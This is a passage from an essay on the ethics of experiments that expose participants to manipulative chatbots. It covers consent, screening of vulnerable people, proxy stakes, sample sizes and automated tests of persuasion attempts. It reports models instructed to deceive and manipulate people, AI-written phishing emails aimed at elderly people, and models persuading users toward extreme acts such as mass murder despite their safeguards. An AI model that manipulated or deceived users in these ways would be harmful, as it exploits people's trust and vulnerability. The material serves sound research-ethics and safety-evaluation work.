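A person can reasonably care who is listening to her as well as how good the answer is. These people may therefore not be merely prejudiced against AI, even if hiding the source gives them a better reply than they would have chosen. Someone who learned that a hired writer had written a friend's condolence letter to her might feel cheated, however well it was written.

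Participants in *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?* had mixed reactions to the reveal, but they had known all along that they were talking to a chatbot, so they had less reason to be disappointed than someone who thought she had made a human friend.

Researchers could fill this gap by asking participants one question after the debriefing: "Would you have told your partner the same things if you had known?" If a high share answered "no," a board would have a good reason to refuse the next study of that kind.

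### Disclosure laws

Some governments now require AI systems to disclose that they are AI, which these studies conceal from participants. Since August 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required providers to design AI systems that interact with people so that those people know they are dealing with an AI, unless this is obvious. People must be informed by their first interaction at the latest, so disclosing it in a debriefing would be too late. A university that builds a chatbot on a commercial model may count as a provider. It is unclear whether the Act's research exclusions exempt the university from this duty, as it is for the ban on manipulation.

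American state laws are mostly narrower. Since 2019, California has banned the use of bots that mislead people about being artificial in order to sell them something or influence their vote. An experiment in which an AI poses as a human and promotes a product or candidate to Californians might therefore be illegal. An experiment about conspiracy theories probably isn't, and a request for a charitable donation also seems to fall outside the law.

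California and New York also have newer laws on companion chatbots. California requires operators to tell users that a companion is an AI if a reasonable person might think it is human. New York requires a notice at the start of a conversation and at least every three hours if it continues. Legislators had commercial products in mind, but a laboratory that runs a companion for participants in those states could conceivably count as an operator, so it would need legal advice before passing the companion off as a person.

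All these laws apply to machines that pass as human. They don't stop researchers from presenting a human as a machine, as Wizard of Oz studies do, so participants in those studies have to rely on privacy law and the ethics board for protection.

The laws also affect which real situations a study represents. Heidelberg University's *When Artificial Intelligence Creates Stronger Emotional Closeness than a Human* reports that Kleinert and colleagues want clear ethical and regulatory safeguards to ensure transparency. Where such rules exist and companies obey them, experiments with an honest label come closest to what ordinary users will experience. An AI that poses as human then mostly represents fraudsters and covert campaigns. These are still worth studying, but researchers who use the false label should state that this is the threat they are studying, and show why they couldn't learn enough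 about it by truthfully telling participants that they may be talking to either a human or an AI.

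## Who may be exposed: screening and vulnerable participants

Kleinert and colleagues excluded people with mental health problems from their experiment on false labels, presumably because learning the truth about a partner could hurt them more than it would the average student. Many researchers do the same. But lonely and depressed people use chatbots in ordinary life, and a study that excludes them can't show how chatbots affect them.

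Suppose one in ten users of a chatbot is severely depressed, and the chatbot harms 15% of them but only 1% of other users. It then harms 2.4% of all users, and most of the people harmed are severely depressed. Researchers who exclude severely depressed people will report a rate of 1%, and their data won't show the higher rate among the people they excluded. These numbers are invented, but such exclusions are common even in trials of digital tools for mental health. Hall and colleagues cite a review in which 13 of 23 such trials screened out people with more serious illness.

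### How screening works

Researchers usually screen volunteers with self-report questionnaires. In the PHQ-9, a standard one for depression, volunteers rate how often nine symptoms have bothered them over the past two weeks, from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A total of 10 out of 27 conventionally marks moderate depression. The GAD-7 works the same way for anxiety. Researchers can set a maximum score to keep distressed people out, or a minimum score to recruit people who have the problem a chatbot is meant to relieve.

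The ninth item of the PHQ-9 covers thoughts of self-harm or of being better off dead, and researchers often treat it separately. In *User Experience and Early Clinical Outcomes of a Mental Wellness Chatbot*, Graupensperger, Ward and colleagues (2026) tested an early prototype for two weeks on adults with at least mild anxiety or depression. They excluded people who scored above zero on that item, had a serious mental illness, or were already in psychotherapy.

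*Generative AI Purpose-built for Social and Mental Health* (2025) admitted people at higher risk, requiring a score of at least 10 for depression or anxiety. It screened for suicide risk with the Columbia scale and excluded only people who answered yes to items 3 to 6, which run from having thought about a method to having taken steps. Someone who had recently wished she were dead could therefore join this pilot, but probably not the one run by Graupensperger and colleagues. Either rule is defensible. Such thoughts are common in depression, so excluding everyone who has them would exclude many of the people the tool is for, but an untested prototype is a poor choice for them.

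Of the 3,406 people who completed Graupensperger and colleagues' screening, only 184 were eligible. The others were commonly excluded because they lived in the wrong state, had too few symptoms or were already receiving care, and most were not excluded for being too ill. Because the survey stopped at the first disqualifying answer, the researchers can't say how many people they turned away for suicidal thoughts. Readers would need that number to understand more fully whom the results leave out.

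Other eligibility rules can exclude people in need without protecting them. *GPT Chatbots for Alleviating Anxiety and Depression* (2025) reports a trial for Afghan women with low well-being. The researchers rejected 479 applicants whose well-being scores were too high, but they also rejected 369 for limited English or schooling. These 369 may well have had the fewest other sources of help.

### What screening misses

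Before their two-week study of companion chatbots, Deng and colleagues used a survey to screen out people who had serious mental health conditions or were in psychiatric treatment. They then measured participants' depression, loneliness and social anxiety before the first chat. Nearly 44% of the 102 participants fell into one of three groups with raised scores, and 23 people scored high on all three measures.

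A question about treatment can even select the wrong people, because it excludes a depressed person who sees a psychiatrist every month but admits an equally depressed person who has never told a doctor. Hall and colleagues point out that the severity of mental health problems is often underdiagnosed, so many people can't report it accurately even if they want to. Deng and colleagues also used the PHQ-8, a version of the questionnaire that omits the item on suicidal thoughts and so couldn't have identified a suicidal participant.

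Some volunteers misrepresent themselves to get paid. Online studies rarely verify anyone's identity, so a child can enter an adult study by ticking a box.

A screening answer that was true when given can also become outdated. In *A prospective randomized study of patient-centered AI for clinical visit preparation* (2026), users of the Google Health App certified that they had no known mental health disorder, sexually transmitted infection or pregnancy. Some of them later discussed symptoms of these conditions with the AI, possibly because time had passed since they signed up. The researchers had a language model flag such conversations and a clinician review them, then excluded the ineligible participants from the analysis, but only after the conversations had taken place.

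Taking part in a study can itself make someone vulnerable. One of Deng and colleagues' groups consisted of ten people with mild distress. Their depression scores fell during the week with the AI companion and rose again in the week without it. Several approached or passed the threshold for moderate depression. The group was very small, but no questionnaire on the first day could have predicted the rebound. *How AI Companionship Develops* (2025) warns that harmful reliance can form quickly and calls for safeguards beyond the right to withdraw.

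One such safeguard is to check participants for harm throughout the study. Chandra and colleagues used weekly surveys to ask participants whether using AI had worsened their mental health, reduced their time with friends and family, or left them emotionally attached to it. These surveys protect participants only if someone reads the answers within days and can end a person's participation.

Questionnaires on depression and anxiety are also poor measures of how easily someone can be manipulated. A woman whose husband died last month may score low and still be an easy target for a chatbot that exploits loneliness. Boards could ask researchers to add a question that fits the chatbot's topic, such as whether volunteers have recently lost someone close to them or, in a study of financial advice, whether they are in debt.

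### Patients with schizophrenia in a supervised trial

In *A conversational agent as a virtual therapist for patients diagnosed with schizophrenia* (2026), Stefaniak, Gabor-Siatkowska and colleagues worked with 35 inpatients at a psychiatric institute in Warsaw. Most other researchers would have excluded all of them. The patients talked to Terabot, a speaking program that appeared on screen as a man in a hygiene mask. Over five days, in sessions of 20 to 30 minutes, it led them through exercises for managing anger, anxiety and shame.

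Before the trial, ten inpatients from the same ward discussed which emotions troubled them most, and the researchers chose Terabot's three topics from their answers. The developers then tested Terabot on people without a clinical diagnosis. For the trial, the researchers accepted only patients who were stable and whose medication hadn't changed in the past week. They excluded anyone in an acute psychotic crisis, on sedatives or with an active addiction. Terabot also used exercises written in advance, so it could say little that the researchers hadn't foreseen, a protection that a chatbot running on a large language model doesn't offer.

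A facilitator sat in on every session. The two facilitators had no clinical experience and gave no emotional support, but they noted any signs of distress and could alert the patient's psychiatrist. Some patients turned to them for reassurance.

The average score on a scale of psychiatric symptoms went from 2.15 before the trial to 2.02 afterwards, which was not a significant change. Some patients became frustrated or raised their voices. The researchers didn't count these episodes as adverse events because they passed without lasting deterioration, though a broad definition would include them. They concede that they didn't record adverse events systematically and had no formal procedure for escalating problems. The group was also small. If Terabot seriously harmed 8% of such patients, there would still be about a one in twenty chance that a trial of 35 included no cases.

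One of the study's leaders worked on the ward, and a patient may find it hard to refuse someone who helps run her ward. An independent person should ask for consent in such a setting.

The trial is decent evidence that researchers can include people with severe illness if the program is predictable and a psychiatrist is close by. But Terabot was meant to help them. The trial doesn't support exposing the same patients to a manipulative chatbot, which would offer them no benefit and might reinforce delusions.

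### Minors

The experiments described so far recruited adults, but children also use chatbots. Deng and colleagues mention a lawsuit against Character.ai by the parents of a 14-year-old boy who reportedly died by suicide after emotionally charged conversations with one of its characters.

Under American federal rules, researchers who want to study a child normally need a parent's permission and the child's own assent, which means active agreement and not just a lack of objection. A study that poses more than minimal risk must also offer the child a direct benefit, unless the risk is only slightly above minimal and the study is likely to produce vital knowledge about the child's own disorder or condition. Any other study above minimal risk needs approval from the health secretary, who must first consult experts. A chatbot designed to make teenagers dependent has no benefit for them, and being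 a teenager isn't a disorder, so an ordinary review board probably couldn't approve the experiment.

Parental permission is useful in research that involves concealment because researchers can tell the parents exactly what the chatbot will do and give the teenager only a general warning. Someone who knows the teenager well then judges the real plan, which never happens when an adult agrees to be misled. But a teenager who confides in a chatbot because of trouble at home may not want to ask her parents for permission. Boards can waive permission if it wouldn't protect the child, as in cases of abuse, but they must replace it with another safeguard.

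Researchers can avoid exposing any teenager by opening an account as an invented 14-year-old, writing her messages and recording the replies. *Beyond "I Can't Help With That"* (2026) collected real chatbots' answers to messages written as if from young people in vulnerable situations, then asked adults who work with 8- to 18-year-olds whether each answer would leave the user better or worse off. *Persona-Grounded Safety Evaluation of AI Companions in Multi-Turn Conversations* (2026) used software to hold longer conversations with Replika in the role of scripted characters, some of them dealing with self-harm or disordered eating. The researchers had to work with this material, so they arranged regular check-ins and debriefings for themselves.

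Adults who pose as teenagers to test a chatbot may break the platform's rule against false ages. This objection is weak because the rule exists mainly to protect children, and no child is at risk. The method's scientific limits are more serious. Adults may misjudge how teenagers write, and a transcript can show that a chatbot gave dangerous advice but not whether a real 14-year-old would have followed it.

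### Older adults and the phishing test

Americans aged 60 and over reported losing nearly $4.9 billion to online fraud in 2024, according to FBI figures cited in *Can AI Models be Jailbroken to Phish Elderly Victims?* (Heiding and Lermen, 2025). Heiding, a Harvard researcher, worked with Reuters journalists to test whether AI-written scam emails fool older people. The reporters had chatbots write several dozen emails and picked the nine that seemed most likely to work, including one that advertised a fake charity for the elderly (Reuters, *We set out to craft a phishing scam*).

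The 108 unpaid volunteers came from a large seniors' community and a seniors' computer club in California. They agreed to take part in "a behavioral study on emails", and an ethics board approved the design. Each person received one to three of the emails. Anyone who clicked the link went straight to a page explaining the study. The researchers took no money or bank details.

Twelve people clicked, or 11%. With so few clicks, the true rate for similar people could be from about 6% to 18%. Heiding and Lermen suspect the volunteers were more cautious than usual because they knew about the study and received several emails within days. Members of a computer club may also be better than most at spotting a scam. But the reporters had chosen the strongest emails, which would raise the rate.

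The consent wording was true, but it didn't tell volunteers that the researchers would try to trick them, the one thing they might have objected to. The researchers could have said that some of the emails might be misleading, then sent them weeks later, when people had stopped looking out for them. The immediate explanation was a strength because it corrected the false belief within seconds, but it reached only those who clicked. The paper mentions no similar message to the other 96, some of whom may still think the charity exists.

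Boards shouldn't treat age itself as a reason for exclusion. One of the people who clicked was an 85-year-old retired physician who had recently given his card details to a real scammer and was saved by his bank. He was able to decide for himself whether to join a study, and anti-fraud measures need to work for people like him. Researchers have reason to check whether volunteers understand the study, particularly if some may have dementia, but a few questions about the consent form do that better than an age limit.

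### Paid volunteers and the freedom to leave

On crowd-work sites, a participant who abandons a task usually loses the fee, which is small for a twenty-minute session but can be substantial in a longer study. Deng and colleagues paid 40 Australian dollars for full participation and 30 for at least six days, so someone who felt worse and stopped on the fourth day apparently got nothing for the chats. Graupensperger and colleagues paid $50 for each week in which a participant used the chatbot for an hour, and $30 for more than half an hour. Both arrangements reward people for continuing chats that might be harming them.

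About 95% of Graupensperger and colleagues' participants stayed for the full two weeks, although fewer than half said they liked interacting with the chatbot. Payment probably kept some of them in the study. But participants with lower incomes were no more likely to reach the paid target, which is some evidence against the worry that the poorest participants feel unable to leave because they need the money.

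In a month-long British trial, *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships* (2025), researchers altered a language model to make it more or less eager to form a relationship, and had about 2,000 Prolific workers talk to it every weekday. Participants earned £12 an hour, plus bonuses for completed weeks. Each week, in one of several tasks on the AI's influence, they also discussed with it whether they were willing to continue in the study. Being able to quit is a participant's main protection, so researchers shouldn't have her discuss that decision with an AI that may influence her. Few people seem to have felt trapped, since 93% said they enjoyed the study, but the unhappiest participants may have left before anyone asked.

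Crowd workers sometimes turn down money. For *The Rise of AI Companions* (2025), researchers paid Character.ai users $4 for a survey and offered another $20 for their chat histories. Only 237 of 1,131 shared them, though some of the others may have declined because it was too much trouble.

Paying participants who leave early is better than cutting the pay, which wouldn't make anyone freer because people would take the same risk for less money. *The Impact of Security and Privacy Controls on Users' Emotional Engagement* (2026) paid in full even those who failed its comprehension checks, and other studies could do the same for anyone who stops early. A few people will leave at once and keep the money, but that cost is modest. Participants also need ways to refuse part of a study. *InterviewPlayground* (2026) had an AI interview people about subjects such as obesity and gave them a button to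 change its line of questioning, so they could avoid a topic without ending the session.

### Exclusion, stages or existing users

Studies of a chatbot built to do harm should exclude all vulnerable people, because nothing offsets the extra danger to someone who is, for example, severely depressed. Researchers should then state whom their results don't cover and how many people they turned away for each reason.

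For chatbots that might help people, Hall and colleagues accept restricted samples in early studies but want large trials before a wide release to include the full range of likely users. A team could expand inclusion in stages, starting with low-scoring volunteers for a few days, then having an independent reviewer examine the results before admitting people with mild symptoms. People with moderate depression would join last, with a clinician on call. The early groups would have to be fairly large, since a team needs about 150 people for a 95% chance of seeing at least one case of a harm that affects one in 50.

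Medical researchers accept more risk in later stages of testing because the treatment may benefit the patients. Exposing people to a manipulative chatbot has no such justification, so these trials should stop at the first stage. Researchers can still include higher-risk people in studies that test a protection. For example, if a warning helps low-risk volunteers resist manipulation, the next study can check whether depressed people notice and understand the warning, without manipulating them.

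Studying only people who already use companion chatbots adds the least new exposure, but it can miss people who quit. *The Rise of AI Companions* covered active users with more than a month's experience, so it excluded anyone who deleted the app after a bad first week. *Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (2026) drew on interviews with 16 people about relationships they had formed with AI companions between the ages of 18 and 25. Some of those relationships had ended, so the study includes a few of the people that studies of current users can miss.

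A study open to everyone can still miss serious harm to a few participants. The British trial recruited a cross-section of UK adults and found that the relationship-seeking AI had no average effect on emotional health, with a margin of error of 0.05 standard deviations. If one user in 50 had got worse by a full standard deviation, the average would have moved by only 0.02, which is within that margin. The researchers warn that vulnerable users may suffer explicit harm. To detect such harm, a team has to recruit enough people at higher risk and commit beforehand to analysing their results separately.

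## Reducing the harm inside the experiment: fictional stakes, short exposure and fewer people exposed

Even healthy volunteers who pass screening could be harmed, so researchers try to make the manipulation itself less dangerous. They can measure a proxy outcome, a harmless or nearly harmless version of the harmful act, such as investing a dollar instead of a pension. They can also shorten the conversation or expose fewer people to it.

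### DeepMind's invented funds, charities and supplements

Akbulut and colleagues used proxy outcomes in their nine experiments with Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which covered public policy, finance and health in each of the UK, the US and India. They kept the stakes far below the threshold of the European ban because they did not think it "defensible to induce real harm".

Participants rated their view on a scale from 0 to 100, learned more about the topic, and then rated their view again. About a third talked with a chatbot instructed to use manipulative tactics. Another third talked with a chatbot that had the same covert goal but was told not to deceive anyone or invent information. The rest read a set of cards that also favoured one side, so the experiments measure what a conversation adds to one-sided reading material, which is less than the conversation's full effect.

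Participants could then act on their views. In the policy experiments they could sign a petition and donate part or all of a $3 or £3 bonus to a civic group. In the finance experiments they divided an imaginary $1,000 or £1,000 between a steady fund and a risky one, then decided whether to stake an extra dollar or pound on that division. The researchers said that a replay of past market data would double, preserve or halve the stake. (The Indian versions used rupees.) In the health experiments participants chose between two supplements, for example a fast sleeping tablet that left many users groggy and a slower one that didn't. They could give up some of their bonus for a three-to-seven-day trial.

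The percentages below are calculated from the paper's counts. The rows on switching include only participants who started out on the other side.

| Outcome | Manipulative chatbot | Chatbot with a covert goal only | Cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance: switched to the promoted fund | 65% | 62% | 35% |
| Finance: staked the extra bonus | 62% | 60% | 52% |
| Policy: switched to the promoted side | 49% | 46% | 31% |
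| Policy: donated to a group on that side | 15% | 15% | 12% |
| Health: switched to the promoted supplement | 55% | 41% | 46% |
| Health: gave up bonus money for a trial | 11% | 10% | 10% |

The chatbots had the most influence in finance, where the odds of switching were 3.4 times as high with the manipulative chatbot as with the cards, compared with 2.1 times for policy and 1.4 times for health. The health result is hard to interpret because the health cards, which imitated reviews from a focus group, were unusually persuasive. Participants also found the health chatbot repetitive and not very knowledgeable, possibly because of the model's safeguards on medical topics.

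The chatbots changed people's opinions more easily than they got people to commit money. Finance was the only topic where they significantly raised the share of people who committed any. The two measures also didn't always go together across countries. Participants in India were more willing than those in the other countries to commit money in the policy and health experiments, although their existing beliefs strengthened less.

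The finance task stands in for losing money on bad investment advice. Its results suggest that a chatbot can change how people divide up a sum and persuade more of them to stake a dollar on the result. They don't show that the chatbot left anyone worse off, because it promoted the steady fund to some participants, and many advisers would recommend that fund. Donating to a cause they have just come to support isn't clearly against people's interests either. The researchers call their measure "persuasive efficacy" because honest arguments may have caused some of the change. Their figures are best read as estimates of an influence that someone could use for harm.

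### Less harm, more deception

To keep the stakes fictional, the researchers had to deceive participants in several ways. Participants in the finance and health experiments believed they were testing a new AI platform, and those in the policy experiments believed that local civic groups were partners in the research. The funds, supplements and civic groups were invented, and nobody ran the market replay. The researchers also forbade participants to leave the browser window, to stop them from looking up the civic groups and finding that they didn't exist.

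If deceiving someone is a process harm, the researchers did a small one to nearly everyone in the study, including the 3,289 people who only read cards. This deception is usually better than using real stakes, because a false belief about an imaginary fund causes the participant no loss and can end with the debriefing, while a real loss may last for years. An invented supplement also has the advantage that nobody can buy it.

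The ban on leaving the window is more troubling, because looking things up is one of the main ways people protect themselves from manipulation. The ban may also have made the chatbots look more effective than they would be against someone with a search engine. The finance task also came close to involving real money when it offered participants a meeting with a professional adviser to apply their new strategy to their own finances. A participant who had just heard a one-sided case for a risky fund might reasonably have taken the offer as an endorsement.

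Some of the untruths were avoidable. Researchers can use real charities, as the experiment with professional canvassers did. If they invent a charity, they owe donors their money back. In investment studies, they can tell participants that the funds are fictional but the bonus is real, then run the replay on old market prices and pay out the result. Untruths are harder to avoid in health studies because real supplements carry risks, though a sleep study might be able to use two ordinary herbal teas.

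### Mock social media posts

Some harmful acts mainly affect people outside the experiment, and researchers can spare those people by having participants perform a mock version. In their fourth experiment, Costello and colleagues tested whether a chatbot that argues for conspiracy theories also leads people to spread them. For ethical reasons, they didn't ask anyone to publish real posts. Instead, 1,272 Americans wrote an imaginary social media post about their chosen theory before and after talking to the chatbot, and rated how likely they would be to share it.

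Three of the four models (Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4) raised belief in the theory by 16 to 23 points when instructed to promote it. But the share of participants who would probably post in its favour rose by only 4 to 9 percentage points, and none of these increases was statistically significant. When the models argued against the theory, that share fell by about 24 points. If the researchers had measured only belief, they might have greatly overestimated how far the false claims would spread.

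Mock posts stand in for real ones that would spread falsehoods to friends and strangers. They are better evidence for comparisons than for absolute numbers, because everyone wrote under the same artificial conditions. Costello and colleagues cite earlier research in which people's stated intentions to share were informative about what they actually shared. But mock posts get no replies, and they may also change how people write. Some may be bolder than usual because their friends won't see the post, while others may be more careful because a researcher will read it.

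This proxy needed no cover story. The instructions told participants to imagine they were posting in public, so they knew nothing would be published.

### Quiz answers with money at stake

A quiz lets researchers measure bad decisions directly, because each question has a right answer. *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (Liu, Salvi and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments. In the first, 888 people earned money for correct answers to ten questions with two options each. Some worked alone. Others chatted about each question with Claude 3.5 Sonnet or with a human who was paid for persuading them. For each question, software randomly assigned the persuader to argue for the right or wrong answer. Quiz takers knew that their partner might be a human or an AI and that the advice "may or may not be helpful".

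People who worked alone got 70% of the questions right. Accuracy fell to 55% when Claude argued for the wrong answer, compared with 62% when human persuaders did, and rose to 82% when Claude argued for the right answer. In the second experiment, DeepSeek v3 cut accuracy by 17.5 points when it misled people and raised it by 8.3 points when it helped them.

Mixing good and bad advice protected participants' earnings. Since about half of Claude's advice was good, the average quiz taker got only about 0.15 fewer correct answers out of ten than they would have alone. With DeepSeek, the loss was just under half an answer. Researchers could make up the lost earnings by paying everyone the maximum at the end, as long as they didn't announce this beforehand.

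The quiz stands in for harmful decisions based on bad advice. It supports a stronger inference than DeepMind's finance task, because a participant who answers wrongly acts slightly against her own interest. The researchers also didn't have to invent an organisation. But they banned web searches, so the quiz, like DeepMind's tasks, shows how people decide when they can't check what they are told.

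The harm a quiz can do depends on which wrong answers participants might come to believe. Believing that Darwin's ship wasn't called the Beagle would do little harm, but the second experiment included the false claims that COVID vaccines affect fertility and that gold has outperformed the American stock market over the last century. A participant who believed either claim could act on it long after forgetting the quiz. An ethics board should therefore read the questions as well as the payment rules, and ask what would happen if someone left believing each wrong answer.

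### Shorter and weaker exposure

Researchers often describe their chats as short, but it matters whether they set a minimum or a maximum length. Akbulut and colleagues required at least five exchanges, so a participant who disliked the conversation had to continue or abandon the task. Costello and colleagues limited chats to ten messages and let participants stop after their second. People sent only four or five messages on average, which was enough for the chatbot in that team's first experiment to raise belief in a conspiracy theory by 13.6 points, so there was little reason to make anyone stay longer.

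Limiting the number of messages doesn't limit how much the chatbot writes. Participants in all four of these experiments wrote about 120 words each, but the chatbot wrote about 820 words per conversation in the first experiment and about 2,580 in the fourth. Researchers who want to control exposure should also cap the length of the chatbot's replies.

Longer conversations may not be more informative. In Liu and colleagues' first experiment, Claude's success at promoting wrong answers fell by about 1.6 percentage points with each question, probably because people noticed that it was unreliable. Researchers studying first impressions can end the conversation well before people notice this. But short exposure is little help in research on companion chatbots, where researchers need to observe trust or attachment as it grows.

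Researchers can also weaken the chatbot's persuasion by telling it to use only accurate claims. When Costello and colleagues did this in their third experiment, where GPT-4o promoted the conspiracy theory, the share of its claims that were clearly false fell from 23% to 6%, and its effect on belief fell from 11.9 points to 4.6. The chatbot could still mislead people by choosing suggestive facts and leaving out context, so researchers can study this kind of manipulation while leaving participants with far fewer falsehoods to unlearn.

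### How many people to expose

A safer chatbot can require a larger study. To see why, suppose researchers compare an exposed group with a control group of the same size. They want an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, using the usual two-sided test with a 5% risk of a false alarm. The number of people they need in each group is approximately

n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / d²

where 1.96 comes from the 5% risk and 0.84 from the 80% chance. The effect, d, is measured in standard deviations. If opinions have a standard deviation of 25 points on a 100-point scale, for example, a shift of 5 points is a d of 0.2, and the researchers need about 392 people per group.

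Because d is squared, halving the effect quadruples the number of people the study needs. Detecting an effect of 0.4 takes only 98 people per group. If the harm to each person is proportional to the effect, the milder manipulation does half as much harm to each of four times as many people, which doubles the total harm. A board may still prefer it, since a slight harm to many people is often easier to justify than a serious harm to a few.

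Researchers can cut the number exposed by making the control group larger. The precision of the comparison depends on 1/n₁ + 1/n₂, where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the two groups, so extra controls can partly replace exposed participants. These combinations all give the same precision as two groups of 392:

| Controls per exposed person | Exposed | Controls | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 392 | 392 | 784 |
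| 2 | 294 | 588 | 882 |
| 5 | 235 | 1,176 | 1,411 |
| 10 | 216 | 2,156 | 2,372 |

With five controls for each exposed person, 157 fewer people face the manipulation, a reduction of 40%, but the study needs 627 more participants overall. At the rate Shen and colleagues paid, about $4 a session, the extra participants would cost roughly $2,500, or $16 for each person spared. That is a small expense for a study of emotional manipulation, though probably an unnecessary one for a study about trivia. Adding many more controls achieves little, because the number of people exposed can never fall below 196.

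This works only if the controls are unexposed. Liu and colleagues mainly wanted to compare AI persuaders with human ones, so both of their main groups had to face persuasion, and only a fifth of the quiz takers worked alone.

They also kept the number of participants down by asking each one more questions. After a pilot in which 35 participants answered five questions each, they doubled the number of questions because this was an efficient way to gain precision, but it also doubled the number of attempts to persuade each person. This is fine for trivia, but for a chatbot that exploits loneliness it would probably be better to expose more people once each. Asking for participants' opinions before the chat as well as after it reduces the number of people needed without exposing anyone to more persuasion. If the two ratings have a correlation of 0.7, adjusting for the first roughly halves that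 number.

DeepMind's results show that the number of participants needed depends heavily on the question. In the finance experiments, the gap between 65% and 35% was so large that about 40 people per group, all starting on the other side, would have been enough to detect it. The researchers had more than 400 such people in each group, so they exposed more people than necessary. For policy donations, detecting the gap between 15% and 12% would have taken about 2,700 people per group, but they had only about 1,200. Proxies that involve real money are usually more informative about harm, but they may require the most people.

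### Stopping early

The researchers couldn't have known these gaps in advance, but they could have looked at the results partway through and stopped once a question was settled. Medical researchers call this a group sequential design. As *Point estimation for adaptive trial designs II* (2022) explains, they analyse the data at set points and end the trial if the result crosses a boundary fixed beforehand. They may stop because the effect is already clear, or for "futility", when the trial is unlikely to find one.

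Fixing the boundary beforehand matters because each extra look at the data adds another chance of a false positive. Two looks at the usual 5% threshold raise the risk to about 8%, so each look needs a stricter threshold. According to *Adding flexibility to clinical trial designs* (2020), a common set of boundaries reduces the expected number of participants by about 15%, but a trial that never stops early is about 10% larger than an ordinary one. Stopping for futility can save more. *Balancing Evidentiary Value and Sample Size of Adaptive Designs* (2025) calculated the savings for animal experiments that used 22.5 animals on average. Stopping early for a clear effect saved slightly more than one animal per experiment, and the best-performing standard design that also allowed stopping for futility saved nearly five.

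Chatbot experiments are well suited to this method because researchers can record the outcome of a persuasion study as soon as the participant gives a rating on a slider, whereas in a medical trial they may wait months for each patient's outcome. The main obstacle is that recruitment websites can fill a study within days, before anyone has analysed the first results. Researchers would have to release places in batches and leave time for analysis between them.

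Researchers also need to monitor the right outcome. *Statistics, ethics, and probiotica* (2008) discusses a Dutch trial of probiotics for acute pancreatitis, whose main outcome was infection. The treatment hardly affected infections, but more of the treated patients died. By the paper's calculation, a plan to stop early for harm, based on deaths, would have ended the trial at about 100 patients. Researchers running a persuasion study could make the same mistake if they tracked only changes of opinion while some participants became distressed.

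Early stopping also has a scientific drawback, because it can bias the estimated size of an effect (*Bayes Factor Group Sequential Designs*, 2026). A study that stops because its first results are alarming will tend to exaggerate the danger. This bias is acceptable if the question is whether a chatbot can manipulate people at all, but less so if a regulator needs to know how many people it would affect.

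### Whether small stakes predict large ones

The main objection to proxies is that effects measured at small stakes may be larger or smaller than the effects on decisions that matter more. Liu and colleagues point out, for example, that changing one's mind about a trivia question has few social consequences, so their participants lacked some of the usual reasons to hold on to their beliefs.

DeepMind's finance results suggest that imaginary stakes may exaggerate a chatbot's influence. The manipulative chatbot's advantage over the cards was 30 percentage points when the money was imaginary and 10 when participants decided whether to stake a real bonus. These were different decisions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of stakes, but it is a reason not to apply the 30-point figure to real savings.

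Experiments with small stakes can still support many useful conclusions, because those conclusions don't depend on the absolute size of the effect. Suppose a company wants to know whether an instruction to use only accurate claims makes its model less able to mislead people. Costello and colleagues found that such an instruction reduced the effect by roughly two thirds. The exact fraction might change at higher stakes, but the instruction would probably not make matters worse. Experiments with small stakes can also compare two models or test a warning label, as long as higher stakes wouldn't reverse the ranking.

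Researchers can also test part of the objection safely by varying the stakes. In a quiz, they could randomly pay some participants 10 pence for a correct answer, others £1 and others £10, so nobody would lose their own money. If a deceptive chatbot reduced accuracy as much at £10 as at 10 pence, it would be more plausible that the effect persists at higher stakes. If the effect shrank steadily as the payment rose, researchers would have a reason to lower their estimates. But each level of payment needs its own exposed group, so learning more about the effect of stakes means exposing more people.

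A bonus paid in an experiment cannot reproduce the stakes of losing a home or deciding to stop taking a medicine. For dangers that serious, a worrying result at small stakes is more useful than a reassuring one. If a chatbot can talk people out of the right answer even when they are paid to get it right, its developer has good reason to add safeguards before there is proof that it can cause severe harm. A developer learns very little about how a chatbot would affect a frightened patient from finding that it barely changes people's choice between two imaginary sleeping tablets.

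## Studying harmful influence without exposing new people

Even a short, low-stakes experiment needs someone to talk to a manipulative chatbot. Researchers can study some questions without recruiting anyone to talk to one. They can test the chatbot on another language model, ask people outside the conversation to judge its replies, or study people who already use such chatbots by choice.

### Testing whether a model tries

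A chatbot can only persuade someone if it tries to, and researchers can observe the attempt without involving a human in the conversation. *It's the Thought that Counts* (Kowal, Timm et al., 2025) introduces a test for this, the Attempt to Persuade Eval. It counts a reply as an attempt if the reply appears to aim at shaping, reinforcing or changing someone's beliefs, attitudes or intended actions, whether or not it works.

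The test uses only language models. The model under test is told to persuade a user of a statement. GPT-4o plays the user, whose initial belief in the statement is between 0 and 20 on a 100-point scale. After each reply, GPT-4o in a separate role judges whether the model tried to persuade the user, and a smaller model identifies refusals. The 600 statements range from harmless opinions to 100 incitements to acts such as mass murder, torture and human trafficking.

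GPT-4o tried to persuade the user on 59 of those 100 incitements, but it refused every time the researchers asked it directly for help with the same acts. Its safeguards covered assistance much better than persuasion, and the researchers found this gap without exposing anyone.

In *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, Kowal, Timm and colleagues (2026) repeated the test on models released in late 2025. GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never complied with requests to persuade on the extreme topics. Gemini 3 Pro complied about 90% of the time, but only about 25% when set to reason for longer. Developers therefore need to run the test with the settings their users will have.

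The automated judge, GPT-4o, is fairly reliable. Three researchers labelled a sample of replies, and GPT-4o agreed with their majority verdict 84% of the time, even though the sample left out easy cases such as outright refusals. It was much worse at rating how strongly a reply tried to persuade, and did hardly better than chance on a 100-level scale.

Because the test gives the model an explicit order, it can't show whether the model would start persuading people by itself. In a follow-up study, models trained further on harmless persuasive text sometimes became more likely to persuade on harmful topics without being asked, according to the page *Matthew Kowal* from FAR.AI, the research organisation where Kowal works.

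The test also can't measure whether the chatbot would convince anyone. This matters little for the worst topics, since a developer can decide that its chatbot shouldn't recruit for a terrorist group without knowing how often it would succeed. Kowal and colleagues say it would be unethical to test such persuasion on people.

### More manipulation without more effect

For milder topics, the chatbot that manipulates most often doesn't necessarily do the most damage. The main evidence for this comes from the public policy experiments of Akbulut and colleagues. The version of the chatbot told to manipulate used manipulative cues in 30.3% of replies, compared with 8.8% for the version with only a covert goal, but it didn't change significantly more minds or get significantly more people to sign a petition or donate.

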